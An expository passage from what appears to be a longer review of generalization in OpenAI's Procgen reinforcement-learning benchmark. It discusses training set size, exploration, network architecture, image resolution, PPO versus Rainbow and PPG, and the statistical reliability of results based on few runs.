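Test scores start to improve noticeably at around 500 to 1,000 training levels, and by 10,000 they have caught up with training scores. The earlier CoinRun results follow the same pattern. With 500 training levels, IMPALA-CNN agents had clearly learned something general, but their test scores were still 19 points below their training scores.

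Even so, OpenAI's smaller number is too strict to be a minimum for every game. In the BossFight graph, all training and test scores appear to lie between about 8 and 12 out of a possible 13, even for agents trained on only 100 levels. A blind agent scores 0.5. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, agents trained on 200 easy levels for just 8M timesteps scored 22.9 on new levels of FruitBot, where random play scores −2.7, and 18.4 on new levels of StarPilot, where random play scores 1.7. Easy levels may require less training variety than hard ones, but there is no sign of a threshold that applies to all the games.

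In many games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size, as they had in CoinRun. The researchers again attributed this to an implicit curriculum. They added that exploration seems to be less of an obstacle when levels are more varied, presumably because an agent is more likely to encounter some levels where it can find a reward by chance.

### The baseline with 500 levels

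The standard test trains agents on a single set of 500 levels per game, and the researchers made three runs for each game. The scale on the graph of mean normalized scores ends at 0.5, so even on their training levels, agents scored only about halfway between a blind agent and a perfect score. In CoinRun, judging by the graph, they finished fewer than 90 percent of their training levels, compared with 99 percent in the 2018 version, which displayed the character's velocity.

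Most games had a large gap between training and test scores. Cobbe and colleagues warned that in some of the others, the gap was small only because the agents did badly in both training and testing. Plunder is probably one of these, because the scale of its graph ends at 7 points and a perfect agent would score 30.

The table compares these results with those of the first experiment, using scales from the December 2019 version of the paper. The third column gives the highest mark on the scale for the training and test scores of agents trained on 500 levels. The fourth gives the highest mark on the scale for test scores across all seven training sets.

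| Game | Blind agent | 500 levels, training and test | All training sets, test only | Perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plunder | 3 | 7 | 20 | 30 |
| CaveFlyer | 2 | 4 | 10 | 13.4 |
| Heist | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| BigFish | 0 | 12 | 24 | 40 |

In these four games, the best agents in the first experiment, presumably those trained on the most levels, scored higher on unseen levels than agents trained on 500 levels scored on those same 500. Having too few levels therefore made agents overfit and also kept them from learning the game properly. Regularization alone may not fix the second problem.

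*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* also examined how OpenAI's published code produces its test scores. During training, some copies of the game run on test levels, but their data is not used to update the agent. The code reports a running average of the scores from their recent episodes, so the test score covers several successive versions of the agent rather than only the final one. Training scores are measured in the same way, which makes the two fair to compare. Once scores have levelled off, testing the final agent would probably give a similar result.

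The rule for choosing actions can matter far more. The same study tested agents on new levels of Miner after 8M timesteps of training on the easy setting. They scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their policy's probabilities, as OpenAI's agents do. When the same agents always took the most probable action, they scored 0.60, which is below the 1.17 scored by random play.

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) calls Maze and Heist the hardest Procgen games for generalization and notes that for years, new methods did only slightly better on them than a random walk.

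### Poor exploration as a cause of the gap

Most methods for reducing overfitting in Procgen try to change which features the network extracts from the image. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argue in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this neglects a cause specific to reinforcement learning, where agents collect their own training data. An agent that stops exploring once it has found a good route learns little about the rest of the level. On a new level, it may end up in the kind of situation it avoided during training.

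The demonstration used a 5 by 5 grid. During training, the agent always started in one corner and had to reach another corner along the same edge. It gained 2 points for reaching that corner and lost 0.04 for every other move. In the test, the agent started in a third corner. The agents stored a separate value for every action in every square. They used no neural network and saw no picture, so they could not fail by misreading the screen.

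One group of agents usually took the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one, as DQN does. The other group took the action with the highest

value + c × √(log t ÷ N)

where t is the number of timesteps so far, N is how often the agent has tried that action in that square, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is large for actions the agent has rarely tried, so it keeps returning to neglected parts of the grid.

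Each method had 100 runs of 1,000 episodes. Agents with and without the bonus quickly learned the best route from the usual starting point. From the new starting point, agents with the bonus reliably took the best route, while agents without it did much worse and varied widely from run to run. The agents without the bonus had stored poor values for distant squares because they had rarely visited them.

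Counting visits does not work in Procgen, where an agent almost never sees exactly the same picture on two levels. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave one network several sets of outputs, each of which learns from different samples of past play to predict the return. When these predictions disagree, the agent has probably had too little experience of the situation, and the method encourages it to explore there. The method tries to ignore uncertainty that more experience can't remove, which can arise when two levels look identical at some point but lead to different returns.

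On Procgen, the method matched or beat the best existing results, which no similar method based on predicting action values had done before. This is good evidence that exploration matters, but it doesn't measure how much of the generalization gap poor exploration causes. Jiang and colleagues count any increase in test scores after the same amount of play as better generalization, but better exploration can also raise test scores by speeding up learning on the training levels, even if the gap stays the same. They don't claim that poor exploration is the only cause of the gap.

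*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* reports related evidence from agents that learn by imitating people. In Maze and Heist, these agents generalized better when the people had played with some information hidden. Such players have to search for the goal, so their recordings show an agent how to look for it as well as how to walk straight to it.

### The fixed sequence of levels

The experiment most directly aimed at Atari changed how agents moved from one level to the next. In ordinary Procgen training, every episode is a single level that the program picks at random. Here, training worked like this:

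1. Every episode starts on the same level.
2. If the agent finishes it, the episode continues on a second level, which is also always the same.
3. The agent goes on through the sequence for as long as it keeps finishing levels.
4. If it fails at any point, the episode ends and the next one starts again from the first level.

The return is the sum of the rewards from all levels in the episode. The researchers used the easy setting so that agents could make progress, trained for about 200M timesteps and made four runs per game. For the test, they changed only the order of the levels, which was now random.

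Training scores rose steadily in most games as agents became competent at the first several levels. Cobbe and colleagues call this "an illusion of meaningful progress" because, judging by the test scores, the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

According to the Procgen paper, agents rarely got past the 20th level in any game. A rough check is to divide the highest mark on each graph's score axis by the most an agent can earn on one level, which gives the approximate number of levels that the best training scores represent.

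| Game | Highest mark on the scale | Maximum per level | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 1,200 | 10 | 120 |
| CaveFlyer | 600 | 12 | 50 |
| Jumper | 240 | 10 | 24 |
| Maze | 180 | 10 | 18 |
| BigFish | 450 | 40 | 11 |
| Leaper | 75 | 10 | 7 or 8 |
| Heist | 32 | 10 | 3 |

The scales must also fit a band showing the variation between runs, so average scores may be somewhat lower. For most games the numbers are consistent with the researchers' statement, but CoinRun and CaveFlyer agents seem to have got well past the 20th level.

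Adding up rewards over a chain of levels also makes the test scores look worse than they would in an ordinary test. If an agent finishes each new level with probability p, and an episode ends at the first failure, then

expected number of levels finished = p ÷ (1 − p)

An agent that finishes half of all new CoinRun levels would finish one per episode on average and score 10. An agent that finishes 80 percent would finish four and score 40. Both scores look like zero on a scale that goes up to 1,200, so an agent with a flat test curve in CoinRun could still be playing new levels quite well. In Leaper, an agent with an 80 percent success rate would reach more than half the height of the graph, so a low test curve there is stronger evidence of failure. Reporting the share of random levels that agents could finish would have shown how well they played new levels in every game.

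The gap between training and test scores on Procgen is still a serious warning about Atari. The training curves alone gave no reason to suspect a problem. With a few changes to the input, the same PPO implementation also achieved competitive scores on Atari, where it received four consecutive frames at once and played without sticky actions. Those scores can't rule out that it had overfit in the same way.

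But OpenAI did not test any Atari agent on new Atari levels, and its sequence of Procgen levels only approximates Atari. Procgen changes the background and artwork between levels, which helps a network recognize where it is. Many Atari games instead repeat one layout with faster or more numerous enemies. In Breakout, a player who clears the wall of bricks faces the same wall again. Much of what an agent learns on the first screen therefore remains useful on the next.

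The experiment also does not separate the effect of a fixed order from the effect of having few levels. If agents seldom get past level 20, they have effectively trained on only about 20 levels, and agents in the first experiment had already overfit strongly with 100. A comparison with agents trained on the same 20 levels in random order would have isolated the effect of the order. This matters less for judging Atari, where agents face both a fixed order and few levels. The tests on modified Atari games are more direct evidence, and they showed large drops in performance, though often not the near-total failure of OpenAI's fixed-sequence agents.

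### Wider networks and Nature-CNN

OpenAI compared four networks, training them on 500 levels and on the full distribution, with three runs for each. Three of the networks were versions of IMPALA-CNN with one, two and four times the usual number of filters in every layer. The fourth was the much shallower Nature-CNN. When the researchers multiplied the number of filters by k, they divided the learning rate by √k. They also tried other batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data but found no obvious gains.

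Wider networks learned faster from the full distribution of levels and did better on new levels after training on 500, although some games benefited much more than others. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train. In the CoinRun experiments it had only done worse, still finishing 90 percent of levels when trained on an unlimited supply. Many of the sixteen games are apparently harder for it than CoinRun.

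Cobbe and colleagues wrote that multiplying the number of filters by k multiplies the number of parameters by about k², which is true of the convolutional layers but not of the whole network. *Impoola* lists the total parameter counts for the two narrower versions of IMPALA-CNN, and the remaining numbers can be calculated from the layer sizes. The totals include the small output layers.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layer | Total parameters |
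|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN | 76,000 | 525,000 | 609,000 |
| IMPALA-CNN | 98,000 | 525,000 | 626,000 |
| IMPALA-CNN, 2× filters | 389,000 | 1,049,000 | 1,442,000 |
| IMPALA-CNN, 4× filters | 1,552,000 | 2,097,000 | 3,653,000 |

Quadrupling the filters makes the whole network about 6 times as large, not 16 times. Nature-CNN has nearly as many parameters as the narrowest IMPALA-CNN, so a lack of parameters cannot explain its failure. Its small number of layers and lack of residual blocks are more likely causes.

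In the narrowest IMPALA-CNN, 84 percent of the parameters are in the single fully connected layer after the convolutions. The last convolutional layer produces 32 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. The network flattens these into one list of 2,048 numbers and connects each to 256 units. A programming mistake prompted *Impoola* to question this design. A program meant to remove unimportant connections throughout the network removed them only from this layer, and the agent still played well with a tiny fraction of that layer's connections.

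Their network, Impoola-CNN, replaces each grid with its average. With 32 grids, the fully connected layer receives 32 numbers instead of 2,048. Averaging discards most of the information about where an object is, so the agent reacts more consistently when the same fish or enemy appears elsewhere on screen. In a network with twice the usual number of filters, this change cuts the parameter count from 1.44 million to 0.41 million.

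The Impoola experiments trained agents on 200 easy levels for 25M timesteps, with five runs for each of the sixteen games. The largest Impoola-CNN scored 17 percent higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA-CNN tested, with 35 percent fewer parameters. Most of the gain came in games where the player moves around the screen. IMPALA-CNN did better at first in CoinRun and Ninja because these games keep the player at the centre of the screen, so an object's position shows how far away it is. On the hard setting, this advantage faded as training went on.

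Two of the same researchers later helped raise the resolution of the games. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI never justified its choice of 64 by 64 pixels, at which it can be hard to see which way a fish is facing. They built Procgen-HD, which draws the same levels at any resolution, and tested five sizes from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels with networks two, three and four times the usual width.

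In most configurations, agents trained on 200 easy levels had normalized scores of about 0.9 on those levels. On new levels, the best result with IMPALA-CNN was 0.527, at 80 by 80 pixels. Impoola-CNN reached 0.674 at 112 by 112 pixels, 28 percent higher. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that higher resolutions did not help IMPALA-CNN because its fully connected layer grows with the area of the image. A deeper version with a fourth sequence of layers did benefit from higher resolutions.

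Higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball, StarPilot, Maze and Heist. It helped little in CoinRun and Jumper, where obstacles are already easy to see at 64 by 64 pixels. Training at the highest resolution took about 2.7 times as long as at the standard one.

These scores average only the middle half of all runs, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's averages over all the games. A score of 0 is the score of OpenAI's blind agent, although Trumpp and colleagues describe it as equal to random play. According to *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, random play scores below zero in most games, and −0.34 in CoinRun.

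Even the best Impoola agents scored about 0.23 lower on new levels than on training levels. Some of the overfitting that OpenAI reported in 2019 therefore came from its choice of network and its small images, but much of it remains with better networks and larger images.

OpenAI also tested whether agents benefit from information about the recent past. It compared agents that saw one frame, agents that saw the last four frames, and agents with an LSTM, all trained on the full distribution of levels. The three performed about equally well in most games. The LSTM agents did better in Jumper, where the player has to navigate, but their training was unstable in Leaper and Ninja. OpenAI concluded that one frame was enough.

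*Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) gives some reason to revisit that conclusion. Its agents received several consecutive pictures and used filters that extend across time as well as across the picture, which can respond directly to movement. OpenAI's agents had received the extra pictures without filters designed to compare them. Together with more filters per layer and recent improvements to the learning algorithm, the new design reduced the average gap to a perfect score from 0.58 to 0.36. Because this result combines several changes, it does not show how much the extra pictures contributed.

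### PPO against Rainbow

The last experiment compared the sample efficiency of PPO and Rainbow on the full distribution of levels, with three runs per game.

With its usual settings, Rainbow hardly learned anything. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that Procgen's varied levels were the cause. Rainbow updates its network using a sample of past timesteps, and when these come from many different levels, each sample can push the network in a different direction. They steadied the updates by running eight copies of the algorithm and averaging the copies' updates, which greatly improved the results. To save time, they also made each copy's sample 16 times larger, updated the network a sixteenth as often and raised the learning rate by a factor of 4. Each update then used 4,096 timesteps, 128 times as many as with the usual settings.

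After these changes, PPO still performed much more consistently across the benchmark, although Rainbow did significantly better in several games. The researchers could not explain why Rainbow was so unstable in others. The two algorithms also used different discount factors, 0.999 for PPO and 0.99 for Rainbow. The lower value gives distant rewards much less weight, which could have put Rainbow at a disadvantage in games like Jumper, where the only reward comes at the end.

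*Impoola* used 200 easy levels and also found that DQN, even with some of Rainbow's improvements, scored substantially lower than PPO on both training and new levels. But Jiang and colleagues showed that this weakness is not inherent in learning the values of actions. Their agents also choose actions by comparing learned values, and they did well on Procgen once they explored better.

In a typical PPO agent, one network learns both the policy and the estimate of future return. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) identified two drawbacks of sharing a network. Learning one task can interfere with learning the other, and the agent has to reuse its experience equally often for both.

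Their method, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), uses separate networks and alternates between two phases. In one, it trains the policy with PPO and trains the other network to estimate returns. In the other, it teaches the policy network to estimate returns as well, so that both tasks can still share what they learn about the picture. To protect the policy during this phase, PPG minimizes

error in the estimated returns + β × change in the policy's action probabilities

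where β determines how strongly it resists changes to the policy.

PPG learned faster than OpenAI's carefully tuned PPO in nearly every game, again with three runs each. Its developers then varied how often the agent reused its experience. PPO had done best with three passes over each batch. In PPG, a single pass was almost always enough for the policy, while estimates of return improved with up to about six, so PPO's extra passes had apparently helped only with the estimates. The 2019 baseline was well tuned for PPO but far from the best possible with the same games and amount of play. *DNA* (2022), which introduced another method with separate networks, reports mean normalized scores of 0.58 for OpenAI's PPO and 0.75 for PPG on the hard setting.

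### Different versions of PPO and small numbers of runs

*DNA* reports a PPO result of 0.49 from its own runs, instead of 0.58. It used only one run per game, but suggests that the difference came from the way its program rescaled the images. Plunder was affected most.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced a version of Dreamer, an agent that learns to predict how a game will unfold and practises on its own predictions. The paper includes a table of scores on individual games for Dreamer, PPG and two versions of PPO after 50M timesteps on the full distribution of hard levels.

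| Game | OpenAI's PPO | PPO, new version | PPG | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 7.6 | 13.0 | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| Heist | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Maze | 5.0 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Plunder | 11.2 | 4.0 | 13.4 | 23.8 |
| StarPilot | 17.0 | 10.1 | 21.6 | 28.0 |
| Ninja | 6.2 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Mean normalized score, all 16 games | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The two versions of PPO have almost the same overall score but very different strengths. In Heist, OpenAI's version barely beat a blind agent, which scores 2, while the new version scored 6.9. *DNA* had noted oddities in OpenAI's published scores for Heist and Maze and suggested they might come from how OpenAI started those games. In Plunder and StarPilot, OpenAI's version did much better.

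These differences limit what one can conclude from the comparison with Rainbow. Three runs of one program show how much results vary by chance, but not how much they depend on details of the program. It is fairly safe to conclude that PPO is more consistent than Rainbow across sixteen games, but not that either is better at Heist or Plunder, because two versions of PPO differ by 4 points or more in each of those games.

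In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues examined how chance affects results. In their main case study, they ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games with very short training. Researchers usually reported median scores from 3 to 10 runs on these games, but Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing medians reliably would take 50 to 100 runs.

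They also re-examined Procgen, using 10 runs per game on the easy setting for PPO, PPG and four other methods. For each claim that a method X had improved on a method Y, they calculated

probability of improvement = average over all games of the chance that a run of X beats a run of Y

Two equally good methods would each have a 50 percent chance of beating the other. Many of the methods published as improvements had only a 50 to 70 percent chance of beating the methods they were compared with. One method that selects data augmentation automatically had a 40 to 50 percent chance of beating a method it had supposedly surpassed.

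This measure ignores the size of an improvement, so a method that helps greatly in a few games and changes nothing in the rest would also get a modest percentage. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting it with a range of plausible average scores. For the average, they prefer the mean of the middle half of all runs, which a few extreme results can't distort. OpenAI's ordinary mean is less of a problem in Procgen than in Atari, because normalized scores seldom go far above 1. Outliers became a problem when later researchers divided their scores by PPO's instead, which produces huge ratios in games where PPO does badly.

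OpenAI's main findings from 2019, the failure of Nature-CNN and the overfitting to 100 levels, are large effects that appear in most of the sixteen games. With three runs per game, an overall score is also based on 48 runs. Three or four runs are much weaker evidence for a small difference in a single game, such as the benefit of memory in Jumper.
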